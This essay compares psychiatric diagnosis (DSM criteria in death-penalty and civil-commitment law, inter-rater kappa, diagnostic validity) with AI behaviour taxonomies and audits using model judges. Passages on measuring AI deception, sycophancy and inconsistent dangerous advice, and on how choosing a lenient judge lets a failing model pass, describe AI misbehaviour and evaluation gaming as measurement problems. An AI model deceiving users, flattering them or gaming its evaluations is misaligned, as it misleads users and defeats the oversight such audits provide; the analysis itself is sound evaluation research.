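A change to a definition for one purpose can also spread to others. Disability Scoop's *Supreme Court Punts On Deciding How Intellectual Disability Is Defined* (2026) quotes Jennifer Mathis of the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law, who feared that a narrower definition of intellectual disability in death penalty cases could help officials argue for a narrower one when people apply for services.

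### The warning in the manual

The American Psychiatric Association has long cautioned against using the DSM in this way. DSM-IV-TR warned that the clinical considerations behind a category may not be relevant to legal judgments about matters such as individual responsibility. DSM-5's statement on forensic use describes an "imperfect fit" between legal questions and the information in a diagnosis. For example, a psychiatrist may diagnose kleptomania to treat it without judging whether the patient could have resisted a particular theft.

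Judges have quoted the manual anyway, including in decisions about whether a state may execute someone.

### Seventy points

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment forbids executing people with intellectual disability. The justices reasoned that such people are less to blame for their crimes and that the threat of execution is less likely to deter them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court left each state to decide who qualifies. But the Court also cited the medical definition, which requires intellectual functioning well below average, significant limits in adaptive functioning (the skills of everyday life), and onset before age 18. A DSM-IV passage it cited put the upper limit of the mild form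 at an IQ of "approximately 70".

Florida already had a law on the subject, which required an IQ score at least two standard deviations below the mean. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15, so the limit was roughly 70. State senate staff wrote in 2001 that the bill set no fixed IQ level and that the limit could extend to 75. But in 2007 the Florida Supreme Court read the law as a strict cut-off, so a prisoner needed a score of 70 or below before a court would look at any other evidence.

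Freddie Lee Hall, whom Florida had sentenced to death for a 1978 murder, had an IQ score of 71. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, and a sentencing court had found substantial evidence that the disability was lifelong. He had scored between 60 and 80 on nine IQ tests over 40 years, but the court had excluded the two scores below 70 on evidentiary grounds.

An IQ score has a margin of error because illness, practice or lucky guesses can change a person's score from one day to another. Psychologists express this as the standard error of measurement, and the justices in the US Supreme Court case *Hall v. Florida* (2014) used a figure of about 2.5 points. A score of 71 therefore means a true IQ between 68.5 and 73.5 with 68 per cent confidence, and between 66 and 76 with 95 per cent confidence. Someone whose true IQ is exactly 70 will score 71 or more at least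 a third of the time.

The 1987 edition of the DSM explained that an IQ of 70 represents a range from 65 to 75. Florida's judges dropped this margin of error when they turned the description into a rule.

Hall won by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number". States must now let a prisoner present other evidence, such as school records, if the prisoner's score falls within the margin of error. In 2016 the Florida Supreme Court found that Hall was intellectually disabled.

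In his dissent, Justice Alito objected to tying constitutional law to the opinions of private associations, because those opinions change. In 1992 the main American association for intellectual disability raised its IQ cut-off from 70 to between 70 and 75. By 2000 only four states used the new definition, and in 2002 the association went back to roughly 70. Alito also pointed out that the definitions serve many purposes. An official deciding who needs services may care most about everyday skills, while a court deciding on a punishment is more concerned with whether the person understood what they were doing.

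This last point is good, and close to the association's own warning, but it does little to help Florida. The state had borrowed the clinical definition and removed the part about the test's accuracy, rather than devising a definition suited to punishment. Alito's better reply was that Florida let prisoners take the test several times, which is another way of dealing with error.

In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the Court faced the problem of how to interpret repeated tests. Joseph Smith, on death row in Alabama, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. If the errors were independent, the average of 74.6 would be accurate to within about 2.2 points either way, and a true IQ of 70 would be unlikely. But as Kennedy had noted in *Hall*, tests that share a flaw can repeat the same error.

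Alabama's lawyers suggested using the average score, the median, a composite, the overlap of the error ranges, or the highest score. The experts who had examined Smith used none of these methods. They looked at all the scores alongside other evidence and used their judgment, and they disagreed. The trial judge called it a close case and decided that Smith was intellectually disabled.

In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal without saying how courts should combine scores. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the lower courts had never properly examined the question. Justice Alito thought that without a rule, a prisoner's life would depend on which expert the judge believed. Both worries seem justified, because courts that apply a strict cut-off treat a noisy score as exact, while case-by-case judgments may differ from one court to another.

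Even when experts agree, their view does not always decide the case. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner whom experts for both the defence and the state had found ineligible for execution (Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*).

### Two words in the paraphilia criteria

Florida's judges misread a carefully worded entry, but the entry on the paraphilias (persistent, intense and unusual sexual interests, such as paedophilia) was itself badly worded. Its editors have explained how that happened.

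Allen Frances led the work on DSM-IV, and Michael First edited its text. They added a requirement to most disorders in the manual that the condition cause significant distress or impairment, as a reminder that symptoms alone do not amount to a disorder. In the paraphilia section, this requirement replaced the older criterion B, which a person met by acting on sexual urges or being distressed by them. Frances and First also added "or behaviors" to criterion A, which had referred only to sexual fantasies and urges, because these patients usually come to a clinician as a result of their behaviour.

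First and Frances (2008) recount in *Issues for DSM-V* that both changes had unforeseen consequences. Some conservative religious groups took the distress requirement to mean that psychiatrists no longer considered paedophilia a disorder unless it troubled the person who had it. The editors corrected this in 2000 by restoring the old criterion B for paraphilias involving non-consenting victims.

The words "or behaviors" caused more harm. Many American states can confine a sexually violent offender indefinitely in a psychiatric institution after the prison sentence ends. This is constitutional only if a "mental abnormality" caused the offences. State legislatures define that term, but courts give weight to DSM diagnoses when they decide whether an offender meets the definition.

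Read literally, "fantasies, urges or behaviors" means any one of the three is enough. Some forensic evaluators therefore diagnosed a paraphilia from a record of repeated rapes, without separate evidence about what aroused the offender. This made the case for confinement circular, because the crimes were the evidence for the disorder that was supposed to explain them. First and Frances wrote that they never intended this reading, which blurs the line between mental disorder and ordinary criminality. They called the wording the one outright mistake in the manual and asked for its removal.

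DSM-5, published in 2013, introduced a new criterion A for most paraphilias, which requires recurrent and intense sexual arousal that fantasies, urges or behaviour may reveal. In *DSM-5 and Paraphilic Disorders*, First (2014) explains that the aim was to reduce false diagnoses. He adds that nearly any significant change to these criteria has legal effects, because clinicians make the diagnosis largely in forensic settings. The diagnosis also determines which treatment an offender must undergo in prison, and it can count against a parent in a custody dispute.

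The editors' account is strong evidence that people read descriptive wording as a legal test, but weaker evidence about the scale of the harm. First and Frances write that evaluators "sometimes" reasoned this way and give no count. Some offenders might have been confined under another diagnosis, and the editors doubted that changing the wording could settle the dispute over these laws.

### What courts do without a list

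If courts and insurers stopped using the manuals, they would still have to decide cases and claims, and their own criteria may be worse. Texas provides the best evidence for this.

After *Atkins*, the Texas legislature did not define intellectual disability for death penalty cases. In 2004 the state's highest criminal court adopted a definition from a 1992 clinical manual, but it considered the clinical criteria too subjective and added seven questions. These included whether the prisoner's family and friends had thought he was disabled, whether he could lie effectively, and whether the crime took planning. The judges cited no medical or legal source for any of the questions. According to The Arc, a disability organisation, they based them partly on Lennie, the farmhand in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*.

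Bobby James Moore shot a store clerk during a robbery in 1980. At 13 he did not understand the days of the week or that subtraction is the reverse of addition. A lower court accepted six of his IQ scores, which averaged 70.66, and found him intellectually disabled under current medical standards. The high court rejected that finding, relying on only two scores, 74 and 78. The strengths it counted against Moore included living on the streets, mowing lawns and playing pool for money.

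The Supreme Court threw out that decision in *Moore v. Texas* and described the seven questions as "untied to any acknowledged source". Three justices dissented because they thought the IQ scores alone justified the result, but they also found the questions unacceptable. The Texas court ruled against Moore again. In 2019 the Supreme Court reversed it a second time and concluded that he was intellectually disabled, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

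A public list makes bad reasoning easier to catch. The justices could compare Florida's cut-off with the DSM and see what was missing, and First and Frances could trace a problem to two words and ask for their removal. Nobody can check or amend a judge's private idea of what a disabled person looks like in this way. This is a reason to publish criteria, but it doesn't mean they should come from a list written for another purpose. Social Security's rule suggests that an agency can draw on clinical knowledge while writing criteria to suit its own decision.

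### What to expect of the AI lists

A descriptive list becomes a test only when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision without the time or expertise to write a standard, and a list with some authority is available. Both conditions already hold for AI. A purchasing officer who must decide whether a chatbot is "neutral" is in much the same position as a judge who must decide whether a prisoner is disabled. The test is more likely to go wrong if the list's authors can't control how others use it. This is less of a problem in the EU, where the Commission both published the Code of Practice and enforces the AI Act, so it can correct a misreading. It is a serious problem for company research and academic manuals, which anyone can cite in a contract.

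The first prediction is that officials and lawyers will read wording chosen to describe something as a legal test. Suppose a researcher defines deceptiveness as "a tendency to mislead users, shown in a model's plans or outputs", because outputs are what people usually notice. A customer who wants to leave a contract could argue that one misleading output is enough to prove the tendency, which would repeat the mistake with "or behaviors".

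The other prediction is that officials will apply cut-offs without error margins. Under China's 90 per cent line, if assessors draw 1,000 answers at random, a model that gives acceptable answers 89 per cent of the time will pass about one test in six by luck, and a model with a true rate of 91 per cent will fail about one in eight. This sampling error is easier to reduce than the error in a prisoner's IQ score, because an engineer can ask a model 10,000 questions. But a larger sample won't correct systematic errors, such as a classifier labelling satire as incitement.

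The prediction about wording would be wrong if, in the first ten or so published disputes over an official AI category, regulators and courts mostly refused to base a penalty on language written to describe. The prediction about cut-offs would be wrong if most regulators that set numerical limits also published a margin of error and gave borderline systems a further test before penalising anyone.

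## Whether different raters give the same label

China's 90 per cent threshold applies to the share of answers that assessors judge acceptable. If other assessors would have judged many of those answers differently, a company's result depends partly on who marked them. Psychiatrists have documented the same problem in their own work since the 1950s, and their studies show that a reassuring figure for agreement can easily mislead.

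### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters agree, but it makes raters look too reliable when a label is rare. Suppose two people check the same 1,000 model outputs for deception. Each flags 50, and 25 of these are the same. They disagree about 50 outputs (25 that only the first person flags and 25 that only the second does) and agree about the other 950, so raw agreement is 95 per cent. Yet each person flags only half of the outputs that the other flags.

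Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each person had flagged 5 per cent of the outputs at random, both would have flagged 0.25 per cent of them (0.05 × 0.05) and neither would have flagged 90.25 per cent (0.95 × 0.95). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5 per cent, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have the same scale and work for more than two raters.

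Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If the two people had each flagged 500 outputs and still disagreed about 50, raw agreement would again be 95 per cent, but kappa would be 0.90. Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, for which they interviewed 60 people twice. The results for social anxiety disorder matched for 80 per cent of them, but kappa was about 0.3. So a kappa is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how often raters used the label.

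### What DSM-III gained

The comparison of New York with London traced a large difference in schizophrenia figures to the doctors' methods. Nemeroff, Weinberger and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5*, recall a common observation about those years, that a patient's diagnosis depended mainly on where the psychiatrist had trained. A study inside one hospital could have missed this, because members of a group may agree closely only because they share a habit. Two New York psychiatrists who had learned the same broad idea of schizophrenia might have agreed nearly every time and still disagreed with psychiatrists in London.

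In 1974 Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss reviewed the existing studies of agreement. They regarded only a kappa above 0.7 as satisfactory, and concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good". Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, set the 1974 figures beside those from later trials:

| Diagnosis | 1974 review | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
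|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Mood disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 (bipolar I), 0.28 (major depression) |
| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 (generalised anxiety) |

In *The Selling of DSM* (1992), Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins, two professors of social work, disputed the apparent success shown in the DSM-III column. They argued that psychiatrists had claimed far more for the trials than the data supported. One of their objections was that the trials mostly reported agreement on broad classes. If one clinician diagnosed panic disorder and the other a phobia, this counted as agreement because both are anxiety disorders.

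The table partly supports them, because the DSM-5 figures for mood and anxiety are for single disorders, which are harder to agree on. Explicit criteria probably helped, since Spitzer's research criteria had already improved agreement before DSM-III, but these figures can't show how much. Few researchers checked, and Boberg and colleagues suggest that the apparent success of DSM-III led people to assume the problem was largely over.

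### The DSM-5 field trials

Darrel Regier and colleagues describe the next large test in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013). Eleven academic centres enrolled patients as they arrived, including many with several disorders at once, and randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians. The clinicians interviewed the patient separately, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis, then filled in a computerised symptom checklist. In the DSM-III trials, by contrast, both clinicians had rated the same interview for a third of the patients.

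Twenty-three diagnoses had enough patients for a reasonably precise estimate of kappa. Major neurocognitive disorder, roughly what DSM-IV called dementia, had a kappa of 0.78, and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had 0.67. Major depression had only 0.28. A proposed new category of mixed anxiety and depression had a kappa of about zero in adults, meaning that clinicians agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

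At the Houston clinics, for example, where both conditions were common, the kappa was 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression. These figures imply that a patient whom one clinician diagnosed with PTSD had about an 82 per cent chance of getting the same diagnosis from the other. For depression the chance was about 52 per cent.

DSM-5 kept DSM-IV's criteria for depression, so new wording can't explain the low figure. Regier and colleagues attributed much of it to patients with several disorders. Suppose one clinician records PTSD, depression, anxiety and an alcohol problem, while another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. The two clinicians agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three diagnoses. The DSM-IV trials had used carefully selected patients and largely avoided such cases.

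The method of interviewing also matters. Hoyer and colleagues used trained interviewers, a standardised interview and a computer that applied the diagnostic rules, and their kappa for depression was 0.77. Their volunteers were mostly young, and only about half had ever been treated for a psychological problem, so differences in who was interviewed may explain part of the gap. Still, clinicians who interview people in the ordinary way should not expect to match a kappa of 0.77.

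Agreement also varied by hospital. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For borderline personality disorder, it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. All these clinicians had the same criteria, so a single reliability figure for a category can hide large differences that depend on who applies it and to whom.

David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper, Psychiatric News (2012), that reliability was "good to very good" for most diagnoses. On the trials' own scale, reliability was good or very good for 14 of the 23 diagnoses.

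### How much agreement is enough

On the trials' scale, a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 was "good" and 0.60 to 0.79 was "very good". In January 2012, Helena Kraemer, the trials' statistician, and her colleagues wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous", that 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. Psychiatric News reported that they were still analysing the results at the time.

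They mainly argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. They cited studies in which doctors repeated a physical examination. Kappa was between 0.36 and 0.60 for spotting anaemia from the lining of the eyelid, between 0.39 and 0.43 for diagnosing skin infections in children, and between 0.07 and 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

Spitzer, Janet Williams and Jean Endicott objected in a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012). The DSM-III trials had reached 0.66 overall when two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, so they thought anything below 0.6 was a cause for concern. They also pointed out that the researchers who studied skin infections had called their own result "poor", which makes it a weak standard for psychiatry to aim for.

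Kraemer's team replied that the DSM-III figure was itself doubtful. Clinicians in the DSM-III trials chose which patients to evaluate, and the organisers trusted them to work independently and report every result. Only three diagnostic groups had 25 or more patients, and each of the four perfect kappas came from three patients or fewer.

These criticisms of the old trials are convincing, but they do not make a kappa of 0.3 acceptable. Regier and colleagues themselves labelled the range from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" when they published the results. Whether a kappa is high enough should depend on how the label will be used. A researcher who compares two large groups of patients can partly make up for some wrong diagnoses by recruiting more people, but a larger sample does not help a claimant whose benefits depend on one doctor's diagnosis. For a measure used in regulation, this distinction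 matters more than which adjective describes the kappa, but neither side drew it in their exchange.

### Nine cases and 1,038 doctors

Boberg and colleagues tested agreement in 2025 among 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries across Europe and South America. Each doctor read two of nine written cases and chose from a list of 30 ICD-10 diagnoses. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly more often than beginners.

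Some cases were easy, such as one for which 94 per cent of the doctors chose bipolar disorder. For another, which the researchers had written as schizophrenia, 41 per cent chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37 per cent chose schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues think that many doctors fixed on a striking symptom, such as an obsession, and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis under the ICD's rules. If so, the doctors disagreed about which evidence counts most, and averaging over more doctors would not settle that.

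Boberg and colleagues regard 0.48 as a likely upper limit for routine practice, since every doctor had the same information and a short list of options. This is plausible, but a more typical mix of patients might have produced a higher figure. Four of the nine cases were of schizophrenia or a related disorder, and the researchers included so many partly because earlier studies had found schizophrenia hard to diagnose. They also did not ask the doctors to work through the ICD criteria one by one, so their result is better evidence of how doctors diagnose than of how well the criteria work when people follow them.

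### Approving a label and choosing one

The best-known accuracy figure for an AI value taxonomy is 98.8 per cent, from Anthropic's *Values in the Wild*. Huang and colleagues had six reviewers check the values Claude had extracted from 80 conversations. The reviewers thought about which values they would have named, then judged whether Claude's list covered these and whether its reasoning made sense. They approved the result for all but one conversation.

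Having reviewers approve or reject a model's labels is a useful check on whether the labels are sensible, but it doesn't measure independent agreement. A reviewer would probably approve "personal agency" as the label for Claude's advice to reshape a disappointing job, but might also have approved "initiative", "self-advocacy" or "career development". Two people labelling the advice from scratch could easily choose different labels, even though each would approve the other's. The reviewers also saw the model's answer and its reasons before giving their verdict, which makes it easier to agree.

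Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agreement between reviewers. Approval was lower, at 90 per cent, when the model had to pick one of seven options for how Claude had responded to the user's values. The reviewers had trouble telling mild support from strong support, since an assistant is enthusiastic about nearly everything. They were also unsure whether to attribute "religious devotion" to Claude when it wrote a prayer for someone, even though that value clearly shaped the text.

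A proper test would need only two people, or two models from different companies, to independently label the same few hundred conversations from a fixed list of values. Anthropic's shorter list of 339 values would suit this much better than the original list of 3,307, because near-synonyms would cause fewer spurious disagreements.

### Models as judges

Hundreds of thousands of conversations are too many for people to read, so researchers usually have one model judge another. These judges agree well when the question has a right answer. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three models marked short answers about the foundations of early reading. In English, pairs of judges agreed on 92.8 to 96.4 per cent of the answers, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.90. The kappas are lower because they correct for chance agreement, which was high because most of the answers were correct.

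Agreement can also be high when experts prepare the scoring guide carefully. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) had two clinicians rate answers separately to confirm that the guide was clear. The researchers then compared a model judge with the clinicians' consensus and found weighted kappas of 0.78 to 0.86. (A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.)

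The choice of judge makes a large difference when the qualities being rated are vaguer. *StatABench* (2026) compared three models' scores for statistical reports with scores from people. Across qualities such as coherence and innovativeness, the average kappa was 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.25 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Grok-4. Looking for the best model made sense because the purpose was to select a judge. But if a report on another test gave only the best judge's kappa, readers would overestimate how well another judge would agree with people.

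*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of an AI behaviour list. Three models were given the whole of OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave, and each judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the responses. Judges flagging at random at these rates would have agreed about half the time, so Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42.

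In one example, the model gave a parent the home-school science curriculum they wanted, without evolution or climate change. The o3 judge found no fault because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. Both readings are reasonable, because the specification does not settle whether a deliberate omission counts as inaccuracy.

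The method of combining the judges' verdicts mattered even more than the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues counted how often all five OpenAI models broke the specification in the scenarios where those models differed most. The rate was 9.7 per cent when violations were decided by a majority vote of the judges, and 49.4 per cent when one judge's objection was enough. If a regulator did not specify the voting rule, whoever ran the test could change the result fivefold by choosing one rule over the other.

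Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to force a choice between two values, so ordinary conversations should produce less disagreement. The judge models are more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But the researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the rules rather than from mistakes. A more capable judge cannot work out what the drafters meant if they never decided. The EU's ten propensities are mostly short phrases with far less detail than OpenAI's specification, so judges would probably agree even less about "misalignment with human values" unless someone wrote more detailed rules first.

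### When the model itself varies

Two auditors can reach different verdicts on a model because they judge differently or because the model behaved differently for each. Psychiatric diagnoses can differ for the same two reasons. *Moving Toward DSM-5* (Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues, 2010) criticised earlier trials for concentrating on observers of the same interview. That design misses differences between interviewers and changes in patients' answers from one day to the next.

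AI models are similarly inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants. Because the questions have definite answers, the drop reflects the models' behaviour, not disagreement between judges.

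Kelly and colleagues tested simple skills, and values may not vary by the same amount. But their method would also work for values, and an example shows why it is needed. Suppose a model answers each question in a test deceptively one time in ten, at random. Two auditors, who both recognise deception perfectly, each run the whole test once. They will agree on about 82 per cent of the questions (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Yet both will correctly report that the model deceives about 10 per cent of the time.

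So a label for one answer can be useless for predicting the next, even when the overall rate is stable. Auditors can measure disagreement between judges by having several of them read the same saved answers, and variation in the model's answers by having one judge read several fresh sets of answers to the same questions. Psychiatrists could show several raters the same videotaped interview, but they could never repeat an interview with a patient who had forgotten the previous one. Auditors also shouldn't average away the model's variation as noise, because a model that gives safe advice nine times and dangerous advice the tenth has still given a user dangerous advice.

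### How a judge's errors move a pass mark

A regulator that cares only about the overall rate still depends on the judge. Suppose 8 per cent of a model's outputs are bad and the pass mark is 90 per cent, as in China's standard. The model deserves a score of 92 and should pass. Now compare two judges that each catch 80 per cent of the bad outputs but differ in how often they wrongly flag a good one:

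| | 5% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Good outputs flagged | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| All outputs flagged | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Score | 89.0%, fails | 91.8%, passes |

The stricter judge would still agree well with the true labels, with a kappa of 0.64, which is "very good" on the DSM-5 scale. But because good outputs far outnumber bad ones, each extra percentage point of false alarms lowers the score by 0.92 points, while each extra percentage point of bad outputs caught lowers it by only 0.08. A company that may choose its own judge therefore has a strong reason to pick one that rarely flags outputs.

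A lenient judge can also pass a model that should fail. If 11 per cent of outputs are bad, and the judge catches only 60 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good ones, the model scores 91.6 per cent and passes.

A regulator can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of outputs flagged, then divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the first judge in the table, that is (0.11 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), which gives the true figure of 8 per cent. If China's assessors also ran their keywords or classifier on the sample they check by hand, they could estimate the error rates with little extra work. The correction would depend on the accuracy of the hand labels, so the people who assign them would first have to agree with one another.

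### Published figures and routine use

The history of medical classification suggests that published reliability figures for AI taxonomies will come from favourable conditions and that raters will agree less in routine use. The people who draw up a taxonomy usually run its first test and want it to succeed. Clear cases, trained raters and short lists of options are also easier to arrange than the alternatives. DSM-III's trials had several of these advantages, as did the pilot of *Psychopathia Machinalis*, which gave raters three options for each case.

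Agreement declined in psychiatry partly because busy clinicians skip steps that they would follow in a trial. This should matter less for AI, because a model judge can apply the same instructions to every output. If a regulator specifies the judge, its version and its instructions, agreement between auditors who score the same outputs should not fall much. It should fall if each auditor chooses a judge, or if the outputs differ from those in the original test, for instance because they are in another language. Judges from the same company may also score outputs in similar ways, as psychiatrists who trained in the same city may make similar diagnoses. A good validation study would therefore include judges from different companies and rules in more than one language, as *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) does for customer-support conversations in Korean.

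To test the prediction, researchers could take the first ten or so official AI categories with a published kappa and have independent auditors label a random sample of ordinary outputs, using the judges they normally use. The researchers would need to adjust kappa for how common each label is, since rarity alone would lower it. If the adjusted kappa fell less than 0.1 below the published value for most categories, the prediction would be wrong.

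## Whether an agreed label describes anything real

Doctors used to diagnose dropsy, swelling caused by fluid building up in the body. They must have agreed easily on who had it, since anyone can see a swollen leg. But the fluid might come from a failing heart, diseased kidneys or a damaged liver, so the diagnosis was a poor guide to what would happen to the patient or which treatment would help. Doctors now diagnose the failing organ instead.

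A common test for sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, has the same weakness. Researchers often ask a model a question, object to its answer, and count how often the model then changes it. Two auditors who read the transcripts would almost always agree on whether the answer changed. But *BASIL* (2025) points out that the objection may contain good evidence, in which case changing the answer is rational. A simple count does not distinguish between giving in to pressure and taking account of new facts.

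### Five tests of a diagnosis

Ten years before DSM-III, Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, proposed five kinds of study for checking whether a diagnosis was more than an agreed name. The last column of the table suggests rough counterparts for AI.

| Test | In psychiatry | For an AI behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | Symptoms, typical patients, usual triggers | Which prompts and situations bring it out |
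| Laboratory study | Psychological tests, X-rays, post-mortems | Measurements inside the model |
| Exclusion of other disorders | Criteria that rule out similar conditions | Checks that rule out, say, simple ignorance |
| Follow-up study | Whether the diagnosis stays the same over time | Whether the behaviour recurs in new settings |
| Family study | Whether relatives have the same disorder | Whether models built from the same base share it |

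Robins and Guze applied the method to schizophrenia. They concluded from follow-up and family studies that patients with a good outlook had a different illness from those with a poor outlook, not a mild form of the same one. DSM-III later gave some of the patients with a good outlook a separate diagnosis, schizophreniform disorder.

Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, criticised this method because Robins and Guze had assumed that disorders are separate and that the only problem is where one stops and the next begins. When their predictions were imperfect and the family results overlapped, Robins and Guze took this as a reason to refine the criteria, without considering that the two groups might shade into each other. Tall people stay tall and tend to have tall relatives, so "tallness" would pass the follow-up and family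 tests, although no gap separates tall people from everyone else.

Kendell and Jablensky therefore proposed a stricter standard. A diagnosis based on symptoms is valid only if there is a "zone of rarity" around it, meaning few people fall between it and similar conditions or between it and good health. A diagnosis based on something more fundamental, such as a gene, is valid if that feature clearly differs from those of similar conditions. Down's syndrome meets the standard because almost everyone either has extra material from chromosome 21 or does not. Most psychiatric diagnoses had not met it, mainly because hardly anyone had done the right kind of study.

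Kendell and Jablensky distinguished validity from utility, two words that Spitzer had used almost interchangeably. A diagnosis has utility if it gives worthwhile information about a patient's outlook, treatment or background. They considered a diagnosis either valid or not, but thought its utility varied with the user. The concept of schizophrenia, for example, may be invaluable to a psychiatrist and of little use to a criminal lawyer. Utility can also depend on which definition is used for which purpose. The DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia is good at predicting how patients will fare, largely because it requires the illness to have already lasted some time, while a much broader definition works better for studying heredity.

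The strict standard would leave psychiatry with few valid diagnoses, and much of general medicine lacks clear boundaries too. Kendell and Jablensky concede that no natural line divides high blood pressure from normal. Nesse and Stein (2012), in *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, add that doctors in other specialties accept syndromes with several causes and unclear boundaries. The lack of a boundary is therefore a poor reason to abandon a label, though it is a good reason to check separately whether the label can support each decision based on it.

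### Counting the ways to be depressed

Depression shows how much variety one label can cover, since 227 different combinations of symptoms qualify for the diagnosis. A person must have at least five of nine symptoms, including depressed mood or loss of interest. There are 256 ways to choose five or more of the nine, but 29 of them include neither of those two symptoms.

Pairs of patients who share only one symptom get a lot of attention, but they should be rare. If all 227 symptom combinations were equally common, only about one pair in 120 would overlap so little.

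Real patients do vary a great deal, however. In a second paper from 2015, Fried and Nesse found 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 outpatients. (The total can exceed 227 because they recorded opposite changes separately, such as eating more and eating less.) Fewer than 2 per cent of the patients had the most common profile. The data came from STAR*D, an American trial. According to *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, its designers wanted the results to apply to ordinary practice more than those of most trials do.

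The many symptom combinations that qualify for PTSD are weaker evidence against the diagnosis than they look. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dueling Diagnoses* cites a calculation that there are 636,120 of them, yet clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed far better about PTSD than about depression. The number of combinations depends heavily on how many symptoms a committee puts on the list. One illness can also cause different symptoms. Tuberculosis can attack the lungs or the spine, but it is one disease because one kind of bacterium causes it. Different diseases can also look almost identical, as tuberculosis of the lungs and lung cancer sometimes do.

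A study of 3,463 depressed patients is more troubling for the DSM. Fried and colleagues looked at 28 symptoms, including many that are not in the DSM's criteria for depression, such as irritability, anxiety and pain. If the DSM's symptoms were the core of a distinct illness, they should have occurred together more closely than the rest, as fever and rash do in measles, but they did not. A committee could reasonably have written a different list, and clinicians might have agreed on that one just as well.

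### How a working definition came to steer research

Reification means treating a category made for convenience as if it were something discovered. *ADHD and reification* links it to the "nominal fallacy", the belief that naming a set of behaviours explains it. For example, a parent asks why a child can't sit still and is told that the child has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). This answer is circular because restlessness is part of the evidence for the diagnosis.

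Steven Hyman, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) from 1996 to 2001, called the DSM's hold on psychiatric research an "epistemic prison". In *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2010), he writes that most investigators knew the DSM's categories were provisional but used them anyway, because grant review panels almost always required DSM criteria, as did most journals. Some genetics teams collected only enough information to make a DSM diagnosis, so they could not test any other way of grouping their patients.

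The criteria were also more exact than the evidence justified. DSM-III required six months of continuous illness for schizophrenia, while ICD-10 required its main symptoms for only one month. Hyman says there was no empirical basis for choosing six. A fixed number makes agreement easier than a word like "chronic", but the choice of number also affects who gets into a study and how common the illness appears.

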